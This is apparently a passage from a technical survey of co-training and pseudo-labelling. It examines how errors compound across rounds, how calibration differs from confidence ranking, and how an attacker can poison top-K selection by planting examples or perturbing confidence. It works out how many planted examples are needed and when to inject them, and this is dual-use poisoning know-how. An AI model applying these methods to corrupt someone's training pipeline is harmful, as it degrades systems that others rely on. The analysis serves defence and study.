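This advantage can disappear as the models grow alike. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) trained two neural networks to label data for each other, giving each the labelled data in a different order. Their pseudo-labels were more accurate than those from self-training, but when the unlabelled set grew from 20,000 to 30,000 examples, the two methods became about equally accurate. The paper attributes this to the networks becoming too similar.

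### How many planted examples the attacker needs

If *m* planted examples outrank all the others, the attacker's share of the picks, *s*, is *m*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1. Fifty such examples among 50,000 are only 0.1% of the data, but they make up all the picks when *K* is 50. They would make up a tenth of the picks if *K* were 500, and a hundredth if it were 5,000.

The original algorithm removes each selected example from the unlabelled data, so each of the 50 planted examples can be selected only once. But if all 50 were selected in the first round, alongside 12 correct seeds, 81% of the training labels would be wrong. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5, the classifiers would mislabel 42% of the non-planted examples they selected next. If the models instead choose again from all the data in every round, they can select the same 50 planted examples every time.

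In a large dataset, an attacker may need to control only a small share of the data to corrupt one class. Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues (2019), in *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification*, used a single model to rank about 90 million unlabelled images and by default took the top 16,000 for each class. An attacker who could get 16,000 images to the top of one class's ranking would fill that class's quota with less than 0.02% of the collection. Lang and colleagues instead select half of the unlabelled data in the first round and increase the fraction by ten percentage points each round. To supply 10% of the first round's picks, an attacker would have to plant 5% of the data.

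A larger *K* therefore dilutes planted examples but also admits genuine examples that the model is less sure about. Yalniz and colleagues observed that images at the top of a ranking were clean and false positives became more likely further down. *CoVar* (2026) describes the same trade-off for threshold selection, where a lower threshold admits more pseudo-labels but a smaller share of them is correct.

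The model represents this as a higher *a*. Suppose that 10 planted examples enter in every round and *K* doubles from 100 to 200, so that *s* falls from 10% to 5%. With *b* = 0.5, the larger *K* reduces the long-run share of wrong labels only if *a* stays below about 6.6%. If *a* rose to that level and there were no attacker, the larger *K* would increase the long-run share from 4% to 13%. Whether a larger *K* is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

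### Why early errors count for more

The web-page experiment started with 3 positive seeds and added up to two positives per round. It had at most 5 positives after the first round, so one wrong label among them would be at least 20% of the class. After 30 rounds, the same label would be one of about 63, or 1.6%.

A wrong label influences every selection made after it enters. In the model with *b* = 0.5, one extra wrong label from the first round leads on average to about 2.7 more by the end. One that enters in round 15 leads to about 0.4 more, and one from the last round leads to none. An attacker with only a few planted pages would therefore want them selected early.

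Early errors also do more harm because the classifiers have few other labels to learn from. The correct seeds are 60% of the training set after the first round, but less than 5% after the last. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, limited this dilution by including a minimum number of labelled examples in every training batch, and found that this reduced error reinforcement. If correct seeds made up a quarter of every batch in the model, they would weaken the feedback, but planted examples would still be selected, so the long-run share of wrong pseudo-labels under attack would fall only from 21% to 18%.

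### What a small pool protects

Blum and Mitchell refilled their pool of 75 pages gradually, so at most 307 of the 776 unlabelled pages were ever available for selection.

The attack in the table works only if the classifiers select 24 planted pages. If the attacker adds exactly 24 to the store, only about 9 of them enter the pool on average. Even if the classifiers select all 9, spread evenly over the rounds, the share of wrong labels after 30 rounds is about 9%, compared with 17%. To get 24 planted pages into the pool, the attacker would have to add about 66, raising their share of the store from 3% to 8%.

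The pool does less to protect the first rounds, which matter most. With 66 planted pages in the store, the first pool would contain about 6 of them, enough to compete for every positive place in the first three rounds. Once in the pool, a planted page is also more likely to be selected, because it competes with only 74 other pages.

### Adding more rounds

When the model includes an attack, going from 30 to 60 rounds raises the share of wrong labels only from 17% to 18%. Real classifiers often get worse after too many rounds, but the model doesn't reproduce this because it keeps *a* and *b* constant. In practice, *a* rises as the easy examples run out and the classifiers have to pick harder ones, and *b* may also rise as the two classifiers grow alike.

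The best number of rounds is hard to predict. In *Co-training and Self-training for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Mihalcea trained classifiers to identify which meaning an ambiguous noun had in a text. The experiments covered 29 nouns, with 1 to 200 new labels per round, pools of 1 to 5,000 examples and up to 40 rounds. Performance typically rose and then fell, but no setting suited every noun. When Mihalcea chose the settings for each noun on held-out data, co-training averaged 51.7% precision, below the 53.8% achieved without it.

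Using the same setting for all the nouns and only two rounds raised precision to 55.7%. Letting the classifiers from all the rounds so far vote on each answer raised it to 58.4% and made the result less sensitive to when training stopped.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, derived a recursion that gives a best round at which to stop. They studied linear regression in which each model trains on new inputs labelled by the previous model. Repeating this removes some of the random noise in the original labels, but each round also loses some of the true signal, so the error falls at first and later rises. They also give a way to estimate the best round from the data, though they assume there is no attacker.

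### Recomputing the labels

If the models replace all the pseudo-labels in every round, old labels no longer slow the recurrence. If we ignore the seeds, the attack with *b* = 0.5 now makes 17% of the labels wrong after two rounds and nearly 21% after four. The long-run level is the same, because each new set of labels comes from models trained on the previous one.

Recomputing the labels also speeds recovery. If the planted examples stop being selected once 21% of labels are wrong, recomputing brings that share below 5% in five rounds. With permanent labels, if the attack ended after round 30, 13% would still be wrong after another 30 clean rounds. Recomputing therefore helps most when an attack is temporary, or when better models no longer give the planted examples high confidence.

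Experiments without an attacker mostly favour letting labels change. *Self-PU* (2020), which learns from positive and unlabelled examples, got more accurate labels when low-confidence examples could leave the training set than when every selected example stayed permanently. With the fewest seed labels on the web-page data, Ma and colleagues' method reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for standard co-training. Their method revises and removes labels, but it also trains the classifiers in turn instead of in parallel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising labels. Lang and colleagues recommend keeping old labels when the first model is accurate on a small part of the data, and recomputing them when the models can correct mistakes.

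Starting each round with a new model doesn't reliably stop errors either. Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Labeling*, reported that resetting the model before each cycle was one of two keys to good results. But *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) also reset its model each time in a medical-imaging experiment, and results still got worse from one iteration to the next. Resetting removes what the old model had memorised, but the new model still learns from the old model's labels.

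### Where the model is too simple

The overall share of wrong labels hides large differences between classes. If all 24 planted pages in the illustration were added as positives, they would make up less than 10% of all labels but 38% of the positives. The classifiers would be far worse at recognising course pages than the overall figure suggests.

The calculation also treats all wrong labels as equally harmful. *DMT* (2020) points out that errors in pseudo-labels come from the model being trained and so differ from random noise. Even random errors can change which examples are selected. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) randomly changed labels in an image dataset, then scored and selected the examples again. More wrong labels generally led to larger changes in the ranking and selection.

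This matters for the assumption that *s* stays constant. Once the training set contains a few planted pages with false labels, the classifiers may become more confident about similar planted pages and rank them higher in the next round. The attacker's share of the picks would then grow during training, and the long-run figures in the table would be too low. But if the planted pages resemble few honest ones, most later picks may be unaffected, and the figures would be too high.

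## Experiments without an attacker: label quality over the rounds

Co-training can add wrong labels to its own training data even without an attacker. In several published experiments, accuracy rose for some rounds and then fell, or the precision of the selected labels dropped as the classifiers labelled more examples. Any damage from an attacker adds to these losses. The cause of the losses is often hard to identify because many of the experiments changed the views, the selection rule and the number of labels together.

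### Early experiments on language

*Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (Nigam and Ghani, 2000) compared algorithms that learn from labelled and unlabelled text. When the features fell naturally into two independent sets, algorithms that used the split outperformed those that ignored it. When there was no natural split, co-training on an artificial one could still outperform algorithms that used no split.

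In *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, Pierce and Cardie (2001) used co-training to mark simple noun phrases and found that the labels got worse as co-training continued on a large dataset. This seriously limits a method whose main attraction is that it can use large amounts of unlabelled data.

In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, Ng and Cardie tracked a similar decline in detail. Their classifiers decided whether two noun phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. The features for this task have no natural split, so Ng and Cardie divided 25 features into two views in three different ways: at random, by searching for the features that worked best on the labelled data, and by type, with features of wording and grammar in one view and the rest in the other. One text supplied 3,486 labelled pairs, and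 29 others supplied 488,173 unlabelled pairs.

The split by type gave the best results. On the first of two datasets, the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, rose from 55.5 without unlabelled data to 60.1 after 220 rounds. It then declined, and after round 570 it was below 55.5. Each classifier added 50 pairs per round, so when the decline began, they had together labelled at most 22,000 pairs, less than 5% of the unlabelled data.

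By its peak, co-training had raised the share of proposed links that were correct from 52.9% to 81.9%, but had lowered the share of true links found from 58.3% to 47.5%. Ng and Cardie took the low share of true links found as a sign that neither view was enough on its own. They also chose the best settings and the best round using results on the test texts. An operator with few labels would have had no reliable way to know that training should stop at round 220.

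Self-training did better than co-training on both datasets, with F-measures of 64.1 versus 60.1 on the first and 58.3 versus 53.3 on the second. But this version of self-training used a committee of classifiers, each trained on a random resample of the labelled data, and accepted a label only if all of them agreed. Voting alone raised the F-measure on the first dataset from 55.5 to 58.5 before the committee had labelled anything. From there, self-training gained 5.6 points, compared with co-training's 4.6. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the committee rather than from using a single view.

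### Selected precision as coverage grows

Lang and colleagues measured selected precision directly. In one set of experiments, they co-trained DeBERTa, a fairly small pre-trained language model, with a model that combines GPT-3's answers to four prompts, each containing one labelled example. On TREC, a dataset of six types of questions, the GPT-3-based model ranked its predictions by confidence. As its coverage, the share of questions it labelled, rose from 50% to 90%, its selected precision fell for most question types.

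The falling precision didn't make the models worse. The GPT-3-based model's test accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.3%, and DeBERTa finished at 80.6%. The larger training set apparently made up for the extra errors.

Precision would probably have fallen even if the model had stayed the same, because each round accepted pseudo-labels from further down the confidence ranking. The decline therefore doesn't prove that errors were reinforcing one another. Keeping coverage constant would have separated the two possible causes.

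### How a partner corrects errors

For one question type, selected precision rose over the rounds. DeBERTa reduced the share of wrong labels for this type from 61% to 42%. The rough estimate of the feedback rate *b* uses these two figures.

A model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on, even when most of them are wrong, if the errors have no common pattern in its view. Suppose that 100 questions are labelled "person", but only 39 are about people and the other 61 are spread evenly over the five remaining types. Questions about people are still the largest group with that label, since each other type has only about 12. If the model is also trained on many correctly labelled questions of the other types, it can learn what those look like and label many of the 61 correctly. This would be much harder if all 61 were of the same type.

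Besides the different model, a different ranking rule may have contributed to the fall from 61% to 42%. Lang and colleagues ranked DeBERTa's labels by the cut statistic instead of by confidence. This score compares each example with the 20 most similar ones in the model's internal representation and ranks it highly if most of them have the same label. An isolated mistake therefore gets a low rank even if the model is confident about it, but a group of similar mistakes can still rank highly.

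### When correction fails

In a second set of experiments, Lang and colleagues paired DeBERTa with T0, an openly available language model. They left T0's parameters fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", 20 vectors placed before each input. They ranked both models' labels by the cut statistic. The tasks were RTE and CB, which involve judging whether one statement follows from another, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

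| Test accuracy | RTE | CB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 before co-training | 68.9% | 58.9% | 56.4% |
| T0 after co-training | 87.0% | 67.9% | 49.1% |
| DeBERTa after co-training | 86.3% | 67.9% | 48.9% |
| DeBERTa with all correct labels | 93.3% | 95.2% | 86.1% |

On RTE, 90% of T0's first selected labels were correct, and both models later reached high accuracy. On CB, 89% were correct. DeBERTa trained on those labels and then selected half of the data with 98% precision.

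But CB has only 250 training examples, and after Lang and colleagues set some aside for validation, T0 had 112 to train on. At 98% precision, only about two of those would have had wrong labels. T0 still overfitted: it matched these examples too closely and did poorly on others. The accuracy of its next selection fell sharply. DeBERTa then trained on that selection, and the two models became almost identical. With the GPT-3-based model as its partner, DeBERTa reached 86.2% on the same task.

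This decline seems to have started with too little training data rather than with wrong labels. The shortage raised the base error rate *a* in the recurrence, and the exchange then passed the new errors to the other model. High selected precision in one round did not predict the drop in the next. Each result with T0 comes from a single run, so it's unclear how often this would happen.

BoolQ failed instead because the labels were poor from the beginning. After its first training, DeBERTa gave one answer to 3,270 examples and was right on 40% of them. It gave the other answer to 1,848 examples and was right on 66%. Overall, about 49% of these labels were correct, whereas giving every example the second answer would have been right about 62% of the time.

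Lang and colleagues also calculated the sum of the two noise rates, which must be below 1 for Blum and Mitchell's theorem to apply. The sum was 0.93 for DeBERTa's labels and 0.98 for T0's next selection, compared with 0.21 for T0's initial labels on CB. T0's initial accuracy was 56.4%, but its answers contained little information about the correct ones. A partner can correct scattered errors only if the labels contain some information about the class.

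### Pairing a strong view with a weak one

In *Meta Co-Training*, Rothenberger and Diochnos (2023) studied what happens when one view is much less informative than the other. They created views of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by passing each image through two pre-trained models. Each model turned the image into a list of numbers, from which a small network learned to classify it.

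In each round, the two networks labelled the examples they were most confident about, amounting to 10% of the original unlabelled data. If they disagreed about an image, it went back to the unlabelled set. Otherwise, the label entered the other network's training data. The table gives results with correct labels for 10% of the images. The co-training figures come from multiplying the two networks' probabilities, as in Blum and Mitchell's combined classifier.

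| Pre-trained models used as views | First view alone | Second view alone | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and CLIP | 82.7% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| CLIP and EsViT | 80.9% | 75.8% | 82.3% |
| EsViT and MAE | 75.8% | 48.5% | 77.1% |
| DINOv2 and SwAV | 82.7% | 32.6% | 78.5% |
| MAE and SwAV | 48.5% | 32.6% | 30.5% |

Rothenberger and Diochnos tested co-training on all ten pairs of five pre-trained models. Two of the models, MAE and SwAV, provided weak views. The three pairs without either model each did better than their better view alone, but six of the other seven did worse. Co-training on MAE and SwAV was less accurate than SwAV alone. Some of this loss may come from multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities, since a weak classifier that is confidently wrong can override a better one.

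On ImageNet, combining the two views helped after the initial training on correct labels, but accuracy then fell as the networks added pseudo-labels, even for good pairs of views. It fell less when the two views were about equally good. On some smaller image collections, where both views were strong, accuracy rose over the rounds.

The procedure may explain part of the decline. It continues until no unlabelled images are left, so the final rounds must accept the images that were hardest for the networks to classify. It also never removes a label.

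Rothenberger and Diochnos blamed the poor pseudo-labels on weak views rather than on dependence between them. To test for dependence, they trained networks to predict one view from another and then tried to classify images from the predictions. Accuracy never exceeded 0.156%, little better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took this as evidence of independence, but conditionally independent views should have given much higher accuracy. If a good predictor can tell from one view that an image probably shows a dog, it can at least predict the average values for dogs in the other view. The near-zero accuracy suggests that the predictors failed to learn, so the test can't rule out dependence.

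In Meta Co-Training, their proposed alternative, the two networks label random batches for each other instead of selecting examples by confidence. Each network then adjusts its labelling according to whether its labels improved the other's performance on the correctly labelled examples. With DINOv2 and CLIP, accuracy kept improving during training.

This feedback depends on having enough correct labels. With labels for only 1% of the images, Meta Co-Training did worse than ordinary co-training on five of the seven pairs that included a weak view. On the MAE and SwAV pair, it reached 8.1%, compared with 11.4% for ordinary co-training.

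### Can two networks filter each other's mistakes?

Many recent systems give two networks the same data instead of separate views. The networks have the same structure but start from different random parameters. Designers hope the networks will make different mistakes, so that neither trains only on its own errors.

In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) provide one of the better comparisons of self-labelling and cross-labelling. They started from FixMatch, in which a single network labels a slightly altered image and then learns to give a heavily altered copy the same label. They first gave more weight to confident labels and added "complementary" labels, which name a class that the image probably doesn't belong to. Then they added confident labels from a second network.

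| Test accuracy (average of four runs) | FixMatch | With weights and complementary labels | With a second network as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 seed labels | 88.3% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 seed labels | 95.7% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 seed labels | 51.8% | 53.4% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 seed labels | 77.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |

The difference between the last two columns nearly isolates the effect of exchanging labels. The final system predicts with only one of the two networks, so the difference doesn't come from averaging their predictions. With 40 seed labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the exchange added 1.6 percentage points, slightly less than the standard deviation between runs of about 1.8 points.

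When Yao and colleagues removed each network's own pseudo-labels and left only the other network's, the error rate rose by 1.25 points in a test with 250 seed labels. Giving too much weight to the other network's pseudo-labels also increased errors. These results suggest that, in this system, the second network is useful as a limited correction but not as the only source of pseudo-labels.

In *JointMatch*, Zou and Caragea (2023) tracked label quality directly. They trained networks based on BERT, a pre-trained language model, to sort news articles into four topics, using ten labelled articles per topic. As training with FixMatch continued, the share of unlabelled articles in use rose to about 80%, while the accuracy of their pseudo-labels fell below 40%. With JointMatch, in which two networks each produce pseudo-labels only for the other, pseudo-label accuracy stayed high throughout.

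This is strong evidence that self-training can damage its own labels without an attacker. It doesn't show that the second network prevented the damage, because JointMatch also lowered the confidence threshold for classes that were difficult for the networks and gave more weight to examples on which the networks disagreed.

Zou and Caragea therefore also removed one component at a time. Without cross-labelling, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8% on the news articles and from 68.3% to 65.6% on a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers. Removing the adjustable thresholds lowered accuracy on the news articles almost as much, to 83.0%.

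They also compared JointMatch with pairs of networks that trained separately and only averaged their predictions. One pair used FreeMatch, which also adjusts its thresholds by class. With five labelled articles per topic, the FreeMatch pair reached 77.0% and JointMatch 86.0%. With ten, the figures were 85.8% and 87.7%, and with 1,000 they were 89.7% and 90.3%. Exchanging labels seems to help most when seed labels are very scarce, although FreeMatch and JointMatch differ in other ways.

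The main objection to using two networks on the same data, which Zou and Caragea also raise, is that the networks become similar. They try to delay this by giving extra weight to examples on which the networks disagree, but this had only a small effect on accuracy. With equal weights for agreements and disagreements, accuracy on the news articles was 87.9%, compared with 88.4% for the best setting. Training only on disagreements gave 87.7%, probably because it discarded examples that both networks had labelled correctly.

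Yao and colleagues also found that their networks' pseudo-labels agreed more and more as training went on. They argued that the networks remained different because their parameters stayed far apart, but networks with very different parameters can still give the same answers. Error correction depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes, which can't be determined from their agreement on unlabelled data.

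### Separating the effect of top-K selection

The experiments on cross-labelling reveal little about top-K selection, because CLS and JointMatch use weights and thresholds instead. Comparing ordinary co-training with Meta Co-Training doesn't isolate the effect of top-K selection either, because Meta Co-Training not only drops confidence ranking but also replaces permanent labels with temporary ones and uses the seed labels as feedback.

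Ng and Cardie varied K, the number of examples each classifier adds per round, from 10 to 250. The best settings for their two datasets differed in both K and pool size. On one dataset, each classifier took 50 examples from a pool of 5,000 (the top 1%). On the other, it took 100 from a pool of 500 (the top 20%). These results show that the best setting depends on the data, but they don't show the effect of changing K alone.

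Lang and colleagues varied the selected fraction on BoolQ and report that the labels were too noisy at every value they tried. This suggests that changing K can't make co-training work when the first model is too weak. They also propose that a larger first selection might have prevented overfitting on CB, because T0 would have had more than 112 training examples.

They also compared two rules for ranking GPT-3's labels, keeping the cut statistic for DeBERTa in both cases. Ranking by confidence worked better than ranking by the cut statistic. They explain that the cut statistic needs a view in which similar examples lie close together, which DeBERTa's internal representation provides. They give no figures for the difference, but the result suggests that the better ranking rule depends on the view.

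A direct test of confidence ranking would compare selecting the K most confident examples with selecting K at random, using the same seed labels, views and number of rounds. It would also record selected precision in every round, because test accuracy alone can miss a decline in label quality. On TREC, the models improved while most of their selected labels were becoming less accurate.

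## Measurements of confidence: when the highest-ranked labels are wrong

Top-K selection works only if the labels a model ranks highest are more likely to be correct than those it ranks lower. Researchers usually judge confidence scores by calibration instead, and a well-calibrated model can still rank wrong labels first. An attacker can exploit this. In experiments on image classifiers, tiny changes to the images moved most of a model's mistakes to the top of its ranking without changing any of its predictions.

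### Calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

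| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 200 | 0.600 | 0.62 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.800 | 0.79 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 480 | 0.950 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.99 | 20 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.017, which suggests very good calibration on average, but if an operator selects the 20 most confident predictions, half of the new labels are wrong. Those 20 hardly affect the ECE because they are only 2% of all predictions.

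A model can also have a very poor ECE and still rank its correct labels above its wrong ones. Suppose another model gives a confidence of 0.60 to each of its 900 correct predictions and 0.55 to each of its 100 wrong ones. With the same bins, its ECE is 0.305, but its top 900 labels are all correct.

A small attack can also leave the ECE almost unchanged. Fifty planted examples among 50,000 can fill every pick when K is 50, but they can raise the ECE by at most 0.001. An operator would normally calculate the ECE on labelled examples, which wouldn't include the planted ones.

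### Measuring the order instead

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define a ranking error that measures only how well a model orders examples by confidence. They compare the examples the model selects with the best possible selection of the same size. The ranking error is the difference between the two selections in the average probability that a label is correct.

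A model that is right 87% of the time could select up to 87% of its predictions without a mistake if it ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one. The page-based classifier in the web-page experiment began at about that accuracy and selected only 4 of the 75 pages in each pool. Wrong labels in its first selections would therefore come from poor ranking, unless the pool held too few correct predictions to fill a class quota.

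In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured calibration and ranking in language models that decide whether to flag content as harmful. The test used about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, and roughly half the items were harmful. To measure ranking, Hu averaged the error rates of selections of every size, each made up of the most confident predictions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average error over all selection sizes |
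|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81.5% | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 0.195 | 0.096 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 0.146 | 0.093 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.168 | 0.082 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 0.127 | 0.246 |

R1-Distill was more accurate and better calibrated than Qwen, but its confident selections contained more errors on average. The same is true of gpt-4.1-mini compared with Gemma. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking and the second-highest average error, though its low accuracy accounts for part of the error.

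The overall ECE can also hide large differences between classes. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. It flagged 85% of the benign items, so only about half of everything it flagged was harmful. If a co-training system used this model to fill a quota of harmful examples, the accuracy of those labels would depend entirely on how well the model ranked harmful items above the benign ones it had flagged.

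### What temperature scaling changes

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw scores, called logits, by a number *T*, which they choose so that the resulting probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. A *T* above 1 lowers every confidence. Hu fitted one temperature to each of six overconfident general-purpose models and reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing the predicted labels or their order.

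The order can't change when there are two classes. If *z* is the difference between the two logits, the confidence is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−|*z*|/*T*)).

A larger |*z*| gives a higher confidence at any temperature, so the same page always comes first:

| Page | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Top-K selection picks the same pages in both cases. The models then train on the same labels and pick the same pages in the next round, so temperature scaling has no effect on the run unless training also uses the probabilities, for example as weights. With a threshold of 0.95, however, pages A and B pass at *T* = 1 and no page passes at *T* = 2. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) also notes that temperature scaling affects where to put a threshold but never changes the ranking.

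This applies to each classifier's own list. The order could change if an operator merged the candidates from both views into one list and gave each classifier its own temperature. Blum and Mitchell's algorithm avoids this by giving each classifier a separate quota.

With three or more classes, even a single temperature can change the order. Suppose a classifier sorts pages into course, faculty and student pages:

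| Page | Course | Faculty | Student | Confidence in "course" at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Page E ranks first before scaling and page D ranks first afterwards. Page E's confidence falls more because it has two plausible alternatives, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that such changes in ranking are possible but rare. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration meaningfully improved the ranking only when it used richer information about each example.

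Ranking by confidence also requires enough distinct scores to separate the examples. Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every model, these stated scores were better calibrated than the probabilities of the answers. But if a model gives 200 examples the top score and K is 50, the scores can't determine which 50 to take.

### Where confident mistakes come from

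The naive Bayes classifiers in the web-page experiment were prone to overconfidence because they treated every word as separate evidence. Suppose that "homework", "assignment" and "due" are each four times as common on course pages as on other pages, but always occur together. Seeing all three then reveals no more than seeing one. If 22% of pages are course pages, a page with these words has a 53% chance of being a course page. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence three times and gives 95%.

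This error also changes how pages are ranked. If a second page has two words that really are independent, each six times as common on course pages as on other pages, naive Bayes correctly gives it a 91% chance of being a course page but ranks it below the first page. Repeating one word has the same effect when the classifier counts every occurrence, so planted pages that repeat "handouts" can rank first.

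Neural networks can be overconfident about examples unlike any in their training data. Their final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) argues that softmax scores are therefore unsuitable for judging whether an image belongs to any of the known classes.

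Confidence also tends to grow with distance from the boundary between classes. In a simple two-class model, an example with a logit difference of 1.5 gets a confidence of 0.82. An example four times as far from the boundary gets 0.998, even if nothing in the training data resembles it.

A third source of overconfidence is error reinforcement. Suppose a model labels a conference site as a course page with a confidence of 0.90 and then trains on that label. Training reduces the loss, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence. If the confidence rises to 0.99, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010. The model's confidence in the wrong label therefore increases without new evidence. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* of the same kind of feedback loop when language models label training data and pass on their biases.

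### Changing confidence without changing the prediction

Most evasion attacks try to change the predicted class, and *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) notes that the resulting errors often have high confidence. An attacker can also alter the confidence without changing any predictions. This leaves accuracy unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would miss the attack.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on confidence ranking. For each image, the attack finds a small pixel change that would raise the model's confidence. It applies that change if the model's prediction is wrong and the opposite change if the prediction is right. If a change would alter the predicted class, the attack halves it and tries again.

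The attack was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the version with full access to the model, no pixel changed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one brightness level out of 255. EfficientNet, an image classifier, kept its accuracy of 77.7%, but almost all of the most confident 20% of its predictions were wrong. The error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over all selection sizes, rose from 0.069 to 0.553. The worst possible ranking for a model with that accuracy would give about 0.558, so the attack had almost completely reversed the ranking.

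Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an attacker who could see only the predicted labels. This attacker designed the changes on ten other networks and applied them to the target. With pixel changes of up to 0.05, EfficientNet's average error rose to 0.301. ResNet50's rose from 0.070 to 0.457, perhaps because the ten other networks were also ResNet50 networks.

Averaging the predictions of five ResNet50 networks gave only partial protection. The attack still raised their average error from 0.064 to 0.291 when the stand-ins had different designs, and to 0.381 when they had the same design. In Blum and Mitchell's algorithm, the classifiers don't average their predictions before selecting examples, so an attacker needs to disturb the ranking in only one view.

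Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how attacks affected the calibration of a ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The attacks used only repeated queries to the model, and its accuracy stayed at 88.1%.

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Raise all confidences | 0.996 | 0.124 |
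| Lower all confidences | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Raise for wrong predictions, lower for correct ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Set confidences at random | 0.514 | 0.558 |

Raising the confidence of every prediction had the smallest effect on ECE because the model was already accurate and confident. It is still enough to let more mistakes past a selection threshold. For top-K selection, the most dangerous attack is the one that treats wrong and correct predictions differently, because it ranks mistakes above correct labels.

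When confidence started at about 90%, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. An attacker who can alter legitimate examples may therefore find it easier to keep correct labels from being selected than to get wrong ones selected.

*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applied a similar idea to images from outside the model's training distribution. In one example, a small change to a photograph of a house number raised the model's confidence from about 50% to over 90%, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. For one group of networks, however, larger changes made the predictions less confident.

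All these experiments tested attacks on models that had finished training. None retrained a model on the labels it selected under attack, so the effect on co-training is an inference. Poisoning experiments, in which models do train on the altered data, test this effect more directly. An attack that leaves predictions unchanged can harm co-training only if the model already makes mistakes that the attack can move up the ranking, but models usually make some. At the page-based classifier's initial error rate of 12.9%, a pool of 75 pages would contain about ten mistakes, and the classifier selects only four pages from the pool.

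Galil and El-Yaniv list the need to know the true labels as a weakness of their attack. This matters less to an attacker who plants examples and knows their true labels. But that attacker still has to predict how the model will label the examples, and the model changes after every round. In text, the attacker would also add or replace words instead of adjusting pixels.

### Selecting a weak language model's confident labels

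Three studies from 2026 tested related forms of selection in language models. None used two-view co-training or included an attacker, but they provide evidence on when confidence identifies good training labels.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) studied preference labels, which record which of two responses to a prompt is better. They trained a small model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset. The small model then labelled the remaining response pairs, and a larger model trained on those labels. They measured confidence as the difference between the small model's scores for the two responses.

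| Labels used to train the larger model | OPT models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% most confident from the small model | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| All labels from the small model | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels for all these pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |

The percentages show how often a separate scoring model rated the larger model's response higher than the one it gave before this training. They are averages for three datasets, one of which combines the other two.

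This result supports confidence ranking, since training on fewer labels worked better when they were the most confident ones. It doesn't prove that those labels were more often correct, because the most confident pairs may also have been the clearest comparisons, which could make them useful for training no matter who labelled them. Each figure comes from a single run, and the automatic scoring model may have its own biases.

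The best cut-off also varied. For the Qwen models on prompts about helpfulness, taking the top 40% gave 60.2%, compared with 58.7% for the top 30%. Afzali and colleagues raised the figure to 70.8% by keeping every label and giving confident ones more weight. Their method avoids having to choose K, but it would still give a large weight to a confident false label.

### Learning when to trust a label

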